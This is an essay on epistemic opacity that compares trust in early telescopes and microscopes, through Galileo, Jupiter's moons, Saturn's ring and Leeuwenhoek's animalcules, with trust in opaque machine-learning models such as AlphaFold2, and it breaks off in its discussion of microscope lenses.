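# Opaque scientific instruments and the comparison of machine-learning models with them

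## What it means to trust an instrument nobody can explain

Scientists have often worked with instruments whose operation they could not explain. When Galileo pointed a telescope at Jupiter in 1610, he saw small points of light beside the planet that were invisible to the naked eye. He knew that the telescope held two lenses but had no adequate theory of why they made distant things look larger, so he could not work out from the lenses alone whether the points were in the sky or produced by the telescope. A biologist today may be in a similar position. She enters a protein's amino acid sequence into AlphaFold2, a neural network from Google DeepMind, and it returns a three-dimensional structure. She may plan a year of experiments around that structure, yet neither she nor the network's designers can state the rule that leads from the sequence to the structure.

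In *Extending Ourselves*, Humphreys (2004) compared computational methods, which extend people's mathematical abilities, to instruments, which extend their access to the physical world. Philosophers now dispute whether the comparison applies to machine learning, and whether it gives anyone a reason to believe a neural network's output.

Trusting an instrument here means accepting its output as evidence without confirming each result by other means. Duede (2022) observes in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence* that scientists ordinarily trust thermometers this way. Trust between colleagues usually involves more. In *We Have no Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, Koskinen describes a more demanding notion, common in work on scientific communities, in which people can trust only agents who can take responsibility for their choices. By this standard, people can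 trust a thermometer's manufacturer but not the thermometer itself.

### The vocabulary, with a thermometer as the example

An instrument is a device that responds to some property of a thing and turns the response into an output that a person can read or record, such as the height of the column in a mercury thermometer. Modern outputs often pass through other machines before anyone sees them. Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, mentions radio telescopes and scanning tunnelling microscopes, whose outputs other instruments have to process. The Event Horizon Telescope combines radio dishes around the world to make images of black holes, and some practitioners count the image-making algorithms as part of the telescope, according to Doboszewski and Elder (2026) in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*.

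An artefact is a feature of the output that comes from the instrument or the preparation of the sample rather than from the thing observed. For example, the glass bulb of a thermometer shrinks slightly over the years and pushes the mercury up, so an old thermometer can read too high. Calibration is checking an instrument's output against a standard or an already accepted result and correcting it. For a thermometer, this means putting the bulb in melting ice and correcting the scale if the column does not stand at zero.

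The theory of an instrument is an account of how the thing observed produces the output and when that process fails. In a mercury thermometer, the mercury expands more than the glass as both warm, which pushes the column up the tube. The same account sets a limit, since mercury freezes at about −39 °C and the thermometer is useless below that. Someone can calibrate an instrument without having its theory, at least at the points checked. Between and beyond those points, the user needs either the theory or an assumption that the instrument keeps behaving the same way. Traditional accounts of measurement, Žliobaitė (2025) writes in *AI in Science*, assume that an instrument realises a fixed relation between a quantity and a number, that a physical model justifies the relation, and that calibration keeps it stable.

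A black box is a device or method that someone uses for its outputs while ignoring, or not knowing, what happens inside it. Ignoring the inner workings is different from not knowing them. A physicist who could derive the expansion of mercury still treats a thermometer as a black box when she only wants to know the temperature.

### Humphreys's definition of opacity

This lack of knowledge is usually called epistemic opacity, where "epistemic" means relating to knowledge. Humphreys introduced the term into this debate in his 2004 book to describe computer simulations, which calculate step by step how a system changes. *Opacity thought through* (Beisbart 2021) quotes his explanation that the relation between the first and last states of a simulation is opaque because most of the steps "are not open to direct inspection and verification".

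In 2009 Humphreys restated the idea for processes of any kind. A process is opaque to a person X at a time t if X "does not know at t all of the epistemically relevant elements" of it, meaning those that matter for judging its results. Not knowing even one of these elements is enough to make the process opaque to X. Humphreys also defined a stronger form of opacity. A process is *essentially* opaque to X if X's nature makes it impossible for X to know all of these elements.

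The weaker kind of opacity is very common, depends on the person and the date, and can be removed by study. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* (2013, revised February 2026) gives bookbinding as an example of a process that is opaque to some people in this sense, and reports the complaint that people therefore learn little about any particular technology from the label. Essential opacity is more serious. Humphreys attributed it to most processes in computational science, because the calculations are too fast and too complex for any person or group to follow.

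The definition depends largely on the phrase "epistemically relevant elements", which Beisbart argues is unclear. If the elements of a climate simulation are large units, such as the calculation of the whole state of the atmosphere at one time, there are few enough of them for a scientist to examine their results, and the simulation is not opaque. If the elements are single additions, nobody can know them all, but it is doubtful that each one is relevant. Beisbart prefers to treat opacity as a matter of degree, so that a method is opaque to the extent that people find it difficult to know and understand why its outcomes arise.

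The objection applies directly to instruments. Humphreys noted that philosophers have long disagreed over whether the user of an instrument must know what goes on between input and output. Anyone who thinks a good calibration record is enough to support a reading will regard the inner workings as irrelevant, and then, if the 2009 definition is read literally, not knowing them does not make the instrument opaque. The definition therefore cannot settle what a user has to know, because applying it already requires an answer to that question.

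### Early lenses, commercial spectrometers and neural networks

People apply the word "opaque" to at least three situations, and the remedy is different in each.

Nobody knew the principle behind the early lenses. A user could take a telescope apart, look through each lens separately and have another one ground, but he still couldn't have explained how it worked. An explanation required research into light and refraction.

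A commercial spectrometer, which measures how much light a sample absorbs or emits at each wavelength, is opaque to the chemist who buys it because it comes as a closed case with some software. The optics is covered in textbooks, and the manufacturer's engineers know the details of the detector and the software's corrections. Wheeler, writing on transparency in tools, points out that an expert can use a device so smoothly that they stop noticing it, yet still be unable to understand its inner workings. The obstacle may be a lack of training or commercial secrecy. Doboszewski and Elder cite COMPAS, a program that courts in the United States use to estimate whether a person will reoffend. Its owner keeps the method private, although the documentation indicates that it is not too complex to understand. In cases like these, someone else has the knowledge the user lacks, and the user's trust in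 the device is partly trust in that person.

The makers of a large neural network face no such barrier. Duede (2022) explains in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* that all of the network's internal numbers can be inspected, even when there are billions of them, and that a computer can carry out every step of the arithmetic. The network is fully transparent in that mathematical sense, but people lack an interpretation of it. They cannot say what its parts correspond to in the thing under study, or how the parts combine to yield a particular output.

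Koskinen argues that this opacity makes trust between researchers difficult, since there is no obvious person to ask and perhaps nobody on the team understands everything that training has put into the network. *Of opaque oracles*, a reply to her argument, offers AlphaFold2 as a counterexample and denies that dependence on such systems creates a new problem for the theory of trust among scientists. Philosophers also disagree about where the opacity comes from. Humphreys traced essential opacity to the nature of the person, whereas Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, holds that some opacity in simulation and machine learning does not arise from the limitations of persons.

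The three situations can occur together. A chemist who buys a spectrometer with a neural network in its software cannot examine how the instrument works, and the engineers who built it may be unable to interpret the network.

### How a learned model is made

A learned model is a mathematical function, often a neural network, with adjustable numbers called parameters that are set by fitting the function to examples. It can be written as f(x; θ), where x is the input and θ stands for all the parameters. *Computer-Based Methods of Knowledge Generation in Science* (Grünke, 2022) describes a neural network as nodes in successive layers. The first layer receives the input, the connections between layers transform the values that pass along them, and the last layer gives the output. The parameters determine what each connection does, and they start at random values, so the first outputs are useless.

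In the most common procedure, supervised learning, the developers have a set of examples for which they already know the right output: photographs with the label "cat" or "dog", or protein sequences with structures that laboratories have measured. They choose a loss, a formula that measures how far an output falls from the right answer. For n examples, with inputs xᵢ and right answers yᵢ, the quantity to reduce is the average

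L(θ) = (1/n) Σ loss(f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ).

An algorithm then changes the parameters a little at a time in the direction that lowers L:

new θ = old θ − η × (slope of L at old θ),

where η is a small step size and the slope records how quickly L rises as each parameter rises.

A case with one parameter shows how the procedure works. Let the function be f(x) = wx, let the only example be x = 2 with right answer y = 6, and let the loss be the square of the error. Starting from w = 1, the output is 2 and the loss is 16. The slope is 2(wx − y)x = −16, so a step size of 0.05 moves w to 1.8. The output is now 3.6 and the loss is 5.76. Another step brings w to 2.28 and the loss to about 2.07, and further steps bring w closer to 3. Training a large network repeats this adjustment for all of its parameters, over many examples.

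Low loss on the training examples proves little, because a function with enough parameters can reproduce its examples and still fail on everything else. Developers therefore keep some examples out of training and run the finished model on those. The population of cases from which the examples come is the training distribution, P. What the developers would like to know is the risk, the average loss over the whole of P:

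R(f) = E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎∼P [loss(f(x), y)].

The average loss on held-out examples estimates R if those examples are drawn at random from P. A good score is therefore evidence about performance on cases like those in P. If the biologist's protein is unlike anything in that population, the score does not estimate the error she should expect.

The held-out test resembles calibration because both compare outputs with answers that people already accept. Duede grants that success on such a test gives strong inductive support for a model's accuracy, but adds that such support typically falls short of what most disciplines require of a finding. A modern thermometer maker also has a physical reason to expect mercury to behave between two fixed points much as it does at them.

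People say that a learned model is "not built to a theory" because its designers choose the architecture (the layers, nodes and connections), the data, the loss and the learning algorithm, but not the rule that results. Grünke contrasts this with simulation, where modellers typically start from a theory of the system and set the parameter values themselves.

Scorzato (2024) warns against an "illusion of theory-free science" because machine learning, like traditional science, depends on model assumptions. The choice of architecture limits which functions training can reach, and the choice of examples determines what counts as a right answer. Fitting to data is also much older than machine learning and does not by itself make a model opaque. Ordinary linear regression fits its coefficients to data too, but unlike the parameters of a large network, each coefficient has a plain meaning, which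 is the change in the output for one unit of change in a named quantity when the others stay fixed.

### The argument from instruments to models

With these terms in place, the case for extending trust from instruments to learned models takes the form of an argument by analogy:

1. Scientists rightly trusted some instruments that were opaque to them.
2. Learned models are opaque in a relevantly similar way.
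3. Therefore scientists can rightly trust some learned models, opaque as they are.

"Rightly" means that the scientists had good grounds at the time. Later proving correct is not enough, since a person can be correct by luck. The conclusion is only that opacity does not rule out trust, which leaves open the question of which models deserve it.

The argument's first premise could be wrong about the history. Early users of an instrument may have been lucky, or their trust may have become reasonable only when someone supplied the theory. They may also have known more about the device than the word "opaque" suggests. Doboszewski and Elder regard the premise as familiar in the philosophy of experiment, and cite Ian Hacking's 1983 discussion of microscopes. Reliabilism, a general view of knowledge, also favours the premise. It holds that a belief is justified if the process that produced it usually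 yields true beliefs, whether or not the believer understands the process. Alvarado has more recently argued against this, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that judging a technical device's reliability requires knowing where its errors come from, and that opacity does most harm when someone needs to know how the device fails.

The argument's other weak point is the claimed similarity between models and instruments. Duede accepts that scientists can be justified in relying on deep learning, the branch of machine learning that uses many-layered networks, but denies that the justification is the same as for instruments. In his view, scientists stand in a different relation to the process inside a network than to the process inside a thermometer. So a critic can reject the second premise and still accept the conclusion on other grounds.

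How hard it is to defend the second premise depends on why the first is true. If a long run of successful checks was enough to justify trust in the telescope, a learned model with a comparable record has a good claim to the same trust. But those checks may have been strong evidence only because glass bends light from a church tower and from a planet in the same way. In that case, a defender of learned models has to find something in them that also stays the same between the cases people have checked and those they haven't.

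## The telescope and its early tests, 1608 to 1659

In the autumn of 1608 the Dutch spectacle maker Hans Lipperhey applied for a patent on a tube with a lens at each end that made distant things look close. Within about a year craftsmen in several Italian cities were selling weak versions of it. By the end of 1610 observations through stronger versions had convinced astronomers in Prague and Rome that Jupiter has four moons. They accepted the moons before any book had given a workable account of how the instrument forms its image. The first such book, Johannes Kepler's *Dioptrice*, came out in 1611. Historians disagree about whether these astronomers had good reasons for their belief.

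### How Galileo built and measured his telescopes

Galileo was teaching mathematics at Padua when news of the tube reached him in 1609. In *Sidereus Nuncius* (1610), the short book that announced his discoveries, he describes fitting two lenses into a lead tube. The front lens, or objective, was convex on one side, and the eyepiece was concave on one side. This first tube made things look three times closer. His second made them look about eight times closer, and a later one more than thirty.

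Albert Van Helden, who translated the book, notes that a magnification of three was the most anyone could get from the lenses sold in spectacle shops. Galileo had to grind his own lenses to go further. According to the dates in Biagioli's *Replication or Monopoly*, he reached a magnification of twenty in about four months and thirty in under seven. He also covered the outer part of the objective, because his lenses were least regular near the rim and the image improved when light came only through the middle.

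Galileo wrote that he had arrived at the instrument "on the basis of the science of refraction". Van Helden doubts that the optics of the day could have guided him much, and Galileo never published the "complete theory" he promised in the book. But we can infer little from his silence about what he knew. Biagioli argues that he kept technical details from other astronomers because he expected them to copy his telescopes quickly and make the next discoveries themselves.

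Modern optics gives a simple rule for the magnification. The focal length of a convex lens is the distance at which it brings parallel rays together. For a concave lens it is the distance to the point from which parallel rays seem to spread once they have passed through. Suppose a small angle α separates two stars in the sky. An objective of focal length F would form images of them a distance Fα apart. The eyepiece, of focal length f, intercepts the light before it gets there and sends it to the eye as two parallel beams with an angle of Fα/f between them. The magnification is the ratio of the two angles:

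M = (Fα/f) / α = F/f.

One of Galileo's surviving telescopes, now in Florence, has an objective with a focal length (F) of about 980 mm and an eyepiece with a focal length (f) of about 48 mm, so it magnifies a little over 20 times (980/48). The lenses must be F − f apart, which is about 932 mm here. Galileo had no such formula. Zik and Hon acknowledge in *Galileo's Knowledge of Optics and the Functioning of the Telescope* that he did not even have the concept of focal length.

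Galileo could still measure the magnification. *Sidereus Nuncius* tells the reader to draw two circles on paper, one with twenty times the diameter of the other and therefore 400 times the area, and to fix both to the same wall. The observer then looks at the small circle through the telescope with one eye and at the large circle with the other, unaided eye. If the circles appear the same size, the telescope magnifies twenty times. Galileo warned that anyone with a weaker instrument would try in vain to see what he had discovered.

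The test requires no knowledge of how lenses work. It relies on overlap, the range in which an instrument's results can be compared with those of the unaided senses. But it checks only one property, so a telescope could pass it and still add coloured edges, double images or extra spots of light.

### Ships, towers and the sky

In August 1609 Galileo took a group of Venetian dignitaries up the tower of St Mark's with a telescope that magnified nine times. One of them, Antonio Priuli, recorded that they could distinctly see places as far off as Chioggia, at the other end of the lagoon. Anyone who suspected a trick could take a boat to Chioggia and check, but nobody could travel to Jupiter to check what the telescope showed there.

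Sceptics objected that the telescope's success on ships and towers did not show that it worked on the sky. Followers of Aristotle had a particular reason to object, since they held that the heavenly bodies consist of a different substance from anything on Earth. Another difficulty did not depend on Aristotle. Schuster points out in *Galileo and the Telescope* that viewers have many everyday clues about how the image of a distant building ought to look, but none for an unfamiliar object in the sky. Some early users felt that the Moon was inside the tube.

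The telescope enlarged the Moon and the planets but made the fixed stars look smaller. Stars that looked like blurred patches to the naked eye appeared as points. Galileo argued that the eye surrounds a bright star with false rays and that the telescope removes them. Schuster regards this as explaining away an anomaly, because Galileo treated the instrument as fully understood when it was not.

The Jesuit mathematician Orazio Grassi, who supported the telescope, drew the wrong conclusion from the same anomaly. He argued in 1619 that magnification decreases with distance, so that the remote stars are barely magnified, and that a comet the telescope barely enlarged must therefore lie beyond the Moon (Gal and Chen-Morris, 2010, *Empiricism Without the Senses*). Galileo replied that a telescope that enlarges the surface of a ball a thousandfold from half a mile away enlarges the Moon, Jupiter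 and a star by the same factor.

The lens rule supports Galileo. The 980 mm telescope magnifies a paper circle on a wall 50 metres away only a few per cent more than it magnifies the Moon, and beyond that distance the magnification hardly changes. A test of magnification on a wall therefore carries over to the sky. But knowing this requires some theory, and in 1619 two competent astronomers still disagreed about it.

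Galileo showed his telescope to sceptical astronomers at Bologna on 24 and 25 April 1610. Giovanni Magini, the professor of mathematics there, attended with his assistant Martin Horky. Right after the visit, Horky wrote to Kepler that the instrument worked wonderfully on earthly objects but badly on the sky, where it showed fixed stars double. According to *Martin Horky*, a page by the Florentine science museum IMSS, Horky and Magini held that Jupiter's moons were an optical illusion. Horky published a pamphlet against Galileo that year.

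Horky did, however, see spots near Jupiter. His pamphlet reports two very small ones on the first night and four on the second, and Biagioli found the same configurations in Galileo's own log for those nights. This match counts against the story, which Schuster repeats about one of Galileo's demonstrations, that only Galileo could see the moons. The disagreement at Bologna was about what caused the spots. Horky had seen the telescope turn one star into two, so he had a fair reason to suspect that it had also produced the spots, and two nights of observation were too few to show him otherwise.

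Some people refused to look through the telescope. Wootton, in *Galileo's telescopes*, says one of them was the philosopher Cesare Cremonini, a good friend of Galileo's. In a letter to Kepler of 19 August 1610 (excerpted on the website Famous Trials as *August 19, 1610*), Galileo complained that many others, in five Italian cities, had seen Jupiter's moons but stayed silent and undecided.

### What changed minds in 1610

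Galileo did not recognise Jupiter's moons at first sight. On 7 January 1610 he noted three stars in a line beside the planet and took them for fixed stars. The next night all three were to the west of Jupiter. On the 10th he saw only two, both to the east, and on the 11th the two had moved farther away. He then concluded that they were travelling with Jupiter, and on the 13th he found a fourth. *Sidereus Nuncius* records more than sixty arrangements of the moons over forty-four nearly consecutive nights, and these records take up about 40 per cent of the text.

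Biagioli considers this tedious record the centre of Galileo's case. A single view could show only bright dots, and early telescopes produced many spurious ones. With a sequence of views, Galileo could show that the dots kept to a narrow line, stayed close to Jupiter and passed from one side of it to the other.

Galileo made the same kind of argument about the Moon. He saw bright points in its dark part, and over two or three hours they grew until they joined the lit region, just as sunlight reaches mountain tops before the plain. Shadows in the lit region always lay on the side of a hollow nearest the Sun and shrank as the Sun rose over it. A flaw in the lens would not explain why the light and shadows followed the Sun's position.

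Kepler accepted the discoveries before he could check them. He received the book on 8 April and answered in a letter dated 19 April, according to the introduction to *Kepler's Conversation with Galileo's Sidereal Messenger* (1965), the English translation of that letter. The best of his telescopes that gave a usable image magnified only ten times, too little to show the moons. He asked Galileo for a better one but did not get it. He later used one that Galileo had sent to the Elector of Cologne to follow the moons from 30 August to 9 September 1610, and then published his nightly observations.

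Others built their own instruments. Antonio Santini, a Venetian merchant with no particular training in optics or astronomy, saw Jupiter's moons by the second half of May. Thomas Harriot saw them in England in October, and Nicolas Peiresc and Joseph Gaultier in France in November. The Jesuit mathematicians of the Collegio Romano in Rome used telescopes that Santini had sent or their own members had made. They observed the moons on four nights between 22 and 27 November, but their senior astronomer, Christoph Clavius, then wrote that they were still not sure whether these were planets. From 28 November they recorded the positions daily. On 17 December Clavius told Galileo that the objects were certainly not fixed stars, since they changed position relative to Jupiter.

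The Jesuits' change of mind is more informative than a quick endorsement would have been. They had no commitment to Copernicus that might have inclined them to see what Galileo saw, and they doubted the first sightings until about two weeks of recorded motion persuaded them. Luca Valerio, a mathematician in Rome, argued in May 1611 that an unchanging cause cannot produce different effects. The same telescope, pointed in the same way at the same planet, therefore could not by itself produce three dots to the west and one to the east on one evening and a quite different arrangement on another. Galileo made a related point that month when he promised 10,000 scudi to anyone who could build a telescope that showed moons around one planet and not around others.

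Galileo worked out the periods of Jupiter's moons later, adding to a case that most astronomers had already accepted. In March 1610 he could say only that the outermost moon took about half a month to complete an orbit. By the spring of 1611 he had corrected this to more than sixteen days and put the innermost moon's period at less than two. In 1612 he published periods for all four moons that, Van Helden says, are virtually the modern ones. An observer who knows the periods can predict where each moon will be on a future night. Galileo was confident enough in such predictions to propose, from 1616, that sailors use them to find their longitude, as the University of Cambridge's *The Telescope* describes.

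### The theory available in 1611

Kepler's *Dioptrice* explained lenses with an approximate rule for how much a ray bends when it passes from air into glass. Kepler took the change in direction to be about a third of the angle of incidence, the angle between the incoming ray and the perpendicular to the surface. He offered this rule for angles up to about 30 degrees.

The exact relation is the sine law, sin i = n sin r, which Descartes published in 1637. Here i is the angle in air, r is the angle in glass, and n is the refractive index, which measures how strongly the glass bends light. Ordinary glass has an n of about 1.5, which gives the following comparison.

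| Angle in air | Angle in glass, Kepler's rule | Angle in glass, sine law |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5° | 1.0° | 1.0° |
| 10° | 6.7° | 6.6° |
| 30° | 20° | 19.5° |
| 60° | 40° | 35.3° |

Kepler's rule is badly wrong at 60 degrees, but a telescope does not use such large angles. If the 980 mm objective has one flat side and an opening an inch wide, about the most Galileo left uncovered, light from a star straight ahead meets the curved surface at no more than about one and a half degrees from the perpendicular. At such small angles, the two rules differ by less than a thousandth of a degree.

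The approximate rule is enough to show why a lens focuses. Take a lens with its flat side towards the sky and a curved side of radius R. A ray that travels parallel to the axis, at a small height h above it, goes straight through the flat side and meets the curved side at an angle of h/R (in radians, the unit in which a small angle equals its arc divided by its radius). By Kepler's rule the angle outside the glass is one and a half times as large, so the ray turns towards the axis by h/2R. It crosses the axis at a distance of

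h ÷ (h/2R) = 2R.

The result does not depend on the height h, so rays at different heights all cross at the same point. This is not quite true for rays farther from the axis, which is another reason covering the rim of the lens sharpens the image. Kepler understood that a spherical surface is not ideal. Gal and Chen-Morris relate that he had already suggested a hyperbolic one in his 1610 reply to Galileo.

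By 1611, a reader of Kepler could say why the tube made things look larger and why distance should not matter. Kepler's theory did not account for the coloured fringes, which were not explained until Isaac Newton's work on colour in 1672. It also came too late to have persuaded Santini or the Jesuits. Harriot had found the sine law years before he saw Jupiter's moons, though he never published it, so in Humphreys's sense the telescope was less opaque to him than to almost anyone else who used one in 1610.

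### Saturn's companions

In July 1610 Galileo pointed his telescope at Saturn and saw three bodies, a large one with a smaller one on each side, almost touching it. He took the small ones for companions of the planet. They were the two ends of Saturn's ring, which his telescope could not resolve well enough to show its shape.

Other observers repeated the mistake. By March 1611 the Jesuits in Rome had confirmed the strange shape of Saturn, as well as Jupiter's moons and the phases of Venus, according to the Edward Worth Library's *Galileo and the Telescope*. They used telescopes that Galileo hadn't made, so their agreement ruled out a defect peculiar to his lenses, but not one shared by all telescopes of that size. The observations lacked convergence, meaning agreement between methods whose sources of error are independent, because all the telescopes showed too little detail.

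A change in Saturn's appearance exposed the error. Unlike Jupiter's moons, the companions did not move from night to night, but late in 1612 Galileo found that they had vanished. In 1616 he saw them again, shaped more like handles. Two solid bodies fixed beside a planet could not disappear and return in a different shape, and for four decades astronomers drew Saturn in various forms without agreeing on what they were seeing.

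In 1659, Christiaan Huygens explained Saturn's changing appearance by proposing that a thin, flat ring surrounds the planet without touching it, tilted to the plane of its orbit. The ring keeps the same direction in space while Saturn takes about twenty-nine years to go round the Sun, so observers on Earth see it open and close, turning edge-on roughly every fifteen years. It is too thin to see edge-on, which is why Saturn appeared alone in 1612. Huygens had a better telescope than Galileo, but he reached the idea largely by asking what single shape could produce all the recorded appearances. He did so in the winter of 1655 to 1656, when the ring was nearly edge-on and little of it was visible. He correctly predicted that the ring would disappear from view again in 1671.

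Records of change over time had thus supported the existence of Jupiter's moons and counted against Saturn's companions, but such records could also mislead. Galileo noticed that Jupiter's moons sometimes looked twice as large as at other times. He ruled out vapours in the Earth's atmosphere, since Jupiter and the nearby stars stayed the same, and suggested that a dense layer around Jupiter dimmed the moons in part of their orbits. Van Helden points out that Galileo reported the moons as dim only when they were close to the planet, and attributes this to Jupiter's glare and the telescope's poor resolution. This artefact changed from night to night because it depended on the real positions of the moons. Applying Valerio's principle would not have revealed it, since the distortion from an unchanging instrument can vary with the scene being observed.

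### The dispute over Galileo's grounds

Paul Feyerabend, the philosopher who wrote *Against Method* (1975), denied that Galileo had good grounds for trusting the telescope. As Biagioli summarises him, the evidence, most of it about the Moon, could not convince anyone without ad hoc assumptions and a good deal of propaganda. The evidence became unproblematic only later, once people had adopted new ways of interpreting what they saw. On this reading, the telescope was opaque in 1610 and trusting it was premature, though fruitful. The argument by analogy for trusting learned models would then lose one of its best-known examples, because its first premise requires that scientists had good grounds for their trust at the time.

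Feyerabend argued, in part, that Galileo used Copernicus's theory to support the telescope and the telescope to support the theory. The apparent sizes of Mars and Venus are an example. If Copernicus was right, the disc of Mars should look about sixty times larger in area at its nearest than at its farthest, and that of Venus about thirty-six times. Schuster gives the naked-eye figures as roughly four for Mars and one for Venus. Galileo reported about sixty for Mars and forty for Venus through the telescope, and a critic could say that he believed the instrument because it gave the results he hoped for as a Copernican.

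The argument is less circular than it looks. Schuster himself explains that the rival system of Tycho Brahe, in which the planets circle the Sun while the Sun circles the Earth, predicts the same sizes and phases of Venus. An astronomer could therefore treat the match as evidence for the telescope without accepting Copernicus's system. The Jesuits did not accept that system, but they did accept the moons of Jupiter. Feyerabend's criticism holds up better for the Moon, where viewers had to interpret patches of light and dark as mountains. According to the Edward Worth Library, Clavius still resisted the idea that the lunar surface was uneven long after he had accepted Jupiter's moons.

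Zik and Hon dispute the other half of the usual story, that Galileo improved the telescope by trial and error without understanding it. They start from Priuli's description of the instrument he saw in Venice, which was about 600 mm long and magnified nine times. Spectacle makers thought that the convex lens magnified and the concave lens only sharpened the view. Someone working from that belief would have kept a standard eyepiece, with a focal length of about 200 mm at the strongest, and looked for weaker and weaker objectives. To magnify nine times, he would have needed an objective with a focal length of 1,800 mm and a tube 1.6 metres long. Priuli's figures require an ordinary objective of about 663 mm and an unusually strong eyepiece of about 73 mm. Zik and Hon conclude that Galileo had a new theory of lenses in combination, which he kept to himself.

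The calculation shows that Galileo departed from workshop practice, but not that he made calculations himself. Zik and Hon consider the alternative that he simply kept trying stronger eyepieces, and ask what could have sustained his confidence as he went from a focal length of 200 mm to 73 mm. One possible answer is that each stronger eyepiece gave a visibly larger image, so he would have seen progress at every step. By the lens rule, with the 663 mm objective, a 200 mm eyepiece magnifies 3.3 times, a 100 mm eyepiece 6.6 times and a 73 mm eyepiece about nine times. Van Helden's judgement that existing optics offered little guidance is compatible with all the measurements.

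If Zik and Hon are right, the telescope was not very opaque to Galileo, so he is a poor example of someone who trusted a device he could not explain. The telescope may still be a good example, because Galileo kept his knowledge from the people he had to convince. Santini, Clavius and others came to trust what they saw without access to any theory he had.

Biagioli finds that these critics rejected the moons because they had not observed for long enough, not because they lacked a satisfactory description of the telescope. On this reading, users of a largely opaque instrument can still have good grounds for a particular result, which is what the first premise of the analogy requires. Duede later uses the telescope in his own comparison with neural networks.

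These grounds supported the claim that four bodies circle Jupiter, but not the broader claim that the telescope was reliable. Observers could follow the four bodies for weeks, and the suspected artefacts would have behaved differently. The same observers, using the same instruments, described Saturn wrongly. Although what the observers of 1610 knew about the telescope did not amount to a theory of it, they knew that its lenses were made of glass, that glass bends light, and that nothing in the tube changed from one night to the next. Valerio's argument depends on the last of these facts.

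## The microscope before and after Abbe's theory, 1665 to 1873

People could check a telescope by viewing a distant building through it and then going to look at the building up close. Microscope users could compare a hair or a mite under the lens with the same object seen by eye, but they could not check details smaller than about a tenth of a millimetre this way. Looking through a microscope is also less like ordinary sight, because the specimen is often thin, nearly transparent and lit from behind. It has often been cut, squashed or soaked, so artefacts can come from the preparation as well as from the lens.

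The microscope's optics were also harder to analyze than the telescope's. Kepler's approximate rule for refraction worked for the small angles in a telescope, but a microscope's lens sits close to the specimen and takes in a wide cone of light. Many rays therefore meet the glass at steep angles, where the approximation fails. For two centuries craftsmen improved the instrument mostly by trial and error. In 1873 the German physicist Ernst Abbe explained how a microscope forms images of fine detail, and his explanation implied that some of the sharpest images did not match the specimen.

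### Hooke, Leeuwenhoek and the pepper water

In 1665 Robert Hooke, who ran experiments for the Royal Society in London, published *Micrographia*, a book of large engravings of insects, seeds and other small things. He warned in the preface that under a microscope it is hard to tell a bump from a hollow, or a shadow from a dark stain. In one light a fly's eye looked like a lattice full of holes, and in sunshine like a surface covered with golden nails. Hooke therefore examined an object in several lights and positions before he drew it. He also changed the specimen when the cut surface of a piece of cork looked vaguely porous. He shaved off a very thin slice, laid it on a black plate and threw light on it with a lens. He could then clearly see the small compartments that he called cells.

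Antoni van Leeuwenhoek, a draper in Delft, made his own microscopes, each with a single small lens. On 9 October 1676 he sent the Royal Society a long letter about creatures in water that were far too small to see with the naked eye. He estimated that a drop held 2,730,000 of them. According to History Today's *The Invention of Microbiology*, the philosopher John Locke said that people had laughed at such stories from Holland.

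Leeuwenhoek compared the creatures' size with that of a grain of coarse sand. McCrone Group's *Doubting Leeuwenhoek* quotes him as writing that a hundred of them in a row would not equal the length of the grain, so a million (100 × 100 × 100) would not equal its bulk. He had also examined melted snow and found nothing alive in it. If his lens had been producing the creatures, they should have appeared in the melted snow as well as in water in which pepper had soaked.

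Leeuwenhoek then sent five signed declarations from eight witnesses with his letter of 5 October 1677, according to the notes in *Alle de brieven. Deel 2*, an edition of his correspondence. Two Lutheran pastors reported seeing at least 200 living creatures in one small portion of water, and a medical student reported seeing as many as 20,000 (both statements are in *1677*, a page on the website Lens on Leeuwenhoek). The declarations made it unlikely that he had invented the animals. But the witnesses had presumably looked through his lenses, and a fault in the lenses would have misled them too.

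The Society wanted to see the animals in London. Nehemiah Grew, an accomplished microscopist, tried and failed, and in November 1677 Hooke took over. *Hooke's Three Tries*, from Lens on Leeuwenhoek, reprints the minutes, which describe three attempts. Hooke had to guess at Leeuwenhoek's method, and he supposed that a very thin glass pipe filled with liquid acts as an extra magnifying lens. On 1 November he tried this with pump water and found nothing. A week later he used water in which pepper had soaked for two or three days, a better microscope, and a new holder that let light reach the specimen from every side. The members still saw no animals.

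By 15 November the pepper had soaked for nine or ten days. This time nine named members, including Grew, saw "great numbers of exceedingly small animals swimming to and fro". The animals looked like clear oval bubbles and moved with the larger end in front. Hooke wrote in his notes, transcribed in Lens on Leeuwenhoek's *Robert Hooke finally succeeded in replicating Leeuwenhoek's observations of little animals*, that he lit the pipe with a glancing light from a candle. The pipe, about as thick as a pig's bristle, appeared three inches wide. Since he knew its real width, he could tell that it looked at least 100 times wider than it was and estimate the size of anything inside it.

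The Society had learned very little from the two failures. Hooke was certain that his microscope could show things much smaller than the animals Leeuwenhoek described, yet he could not say whether the lens, the light, the season or the English climate was to blame. He later thought it most likely that the animals had not yet bred. The Society learned far more from the success, because the creatures moved about in various ways, which a flaw in a lens would not do. By then nobody disputed that the animals existed, but the members argued about where they came from, and Christopher Wren proposed baking the pepper first to kill any eggs. The philosopher Ian Hacking later made interventions like this, in which people act on the specimen, central to his case for believing in what microscopes show.

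### Globules in every tissue

Dead tissue does not move, so microscopists studying it had less evidence to work with. Even blood was difficult to study. In *On the Figure and Composition of the Red Particles of the Blood* (1773), Hewson complained that nearly all physiology books since Leeuwenhoek had called these particles "red globules", on the general assumption that they were spheres. Only a few authors had doubted it.

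In 1823 the French zoologist Henri Milne-Edwards extended the idea to the whole body. He described every tissue he examined as made of globules about 1/300 of a millimetre (3.3 micrometres) across. Bracegirdle (1977), in *J. J. Lister and the Establishment of Histology*, attributes this result entirely to the inadequate lenses on Milne-Edwards's microscope. Xavier Bichat, who had founded the study of tissues a generation earlier, had avoided the problem by refusing to use a microscope and relying on dissection and chemical tests instead.

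A simple lens has two main faults. It bends blue light more than red, so the colours come to a focus at different distances and every edge has a coloured fringe (chromatic aberration). It also focuses rays passing near its rim closer to the glass than rays near its centre, which blurs the whole image (spherical aberration). Both faults get worse as the lens gets stronger. By 1760 opticians had corrected chromatic aberration in telescopes by combining two kinds of glass, but the tiny lenses of a microscope were much harder to correct.

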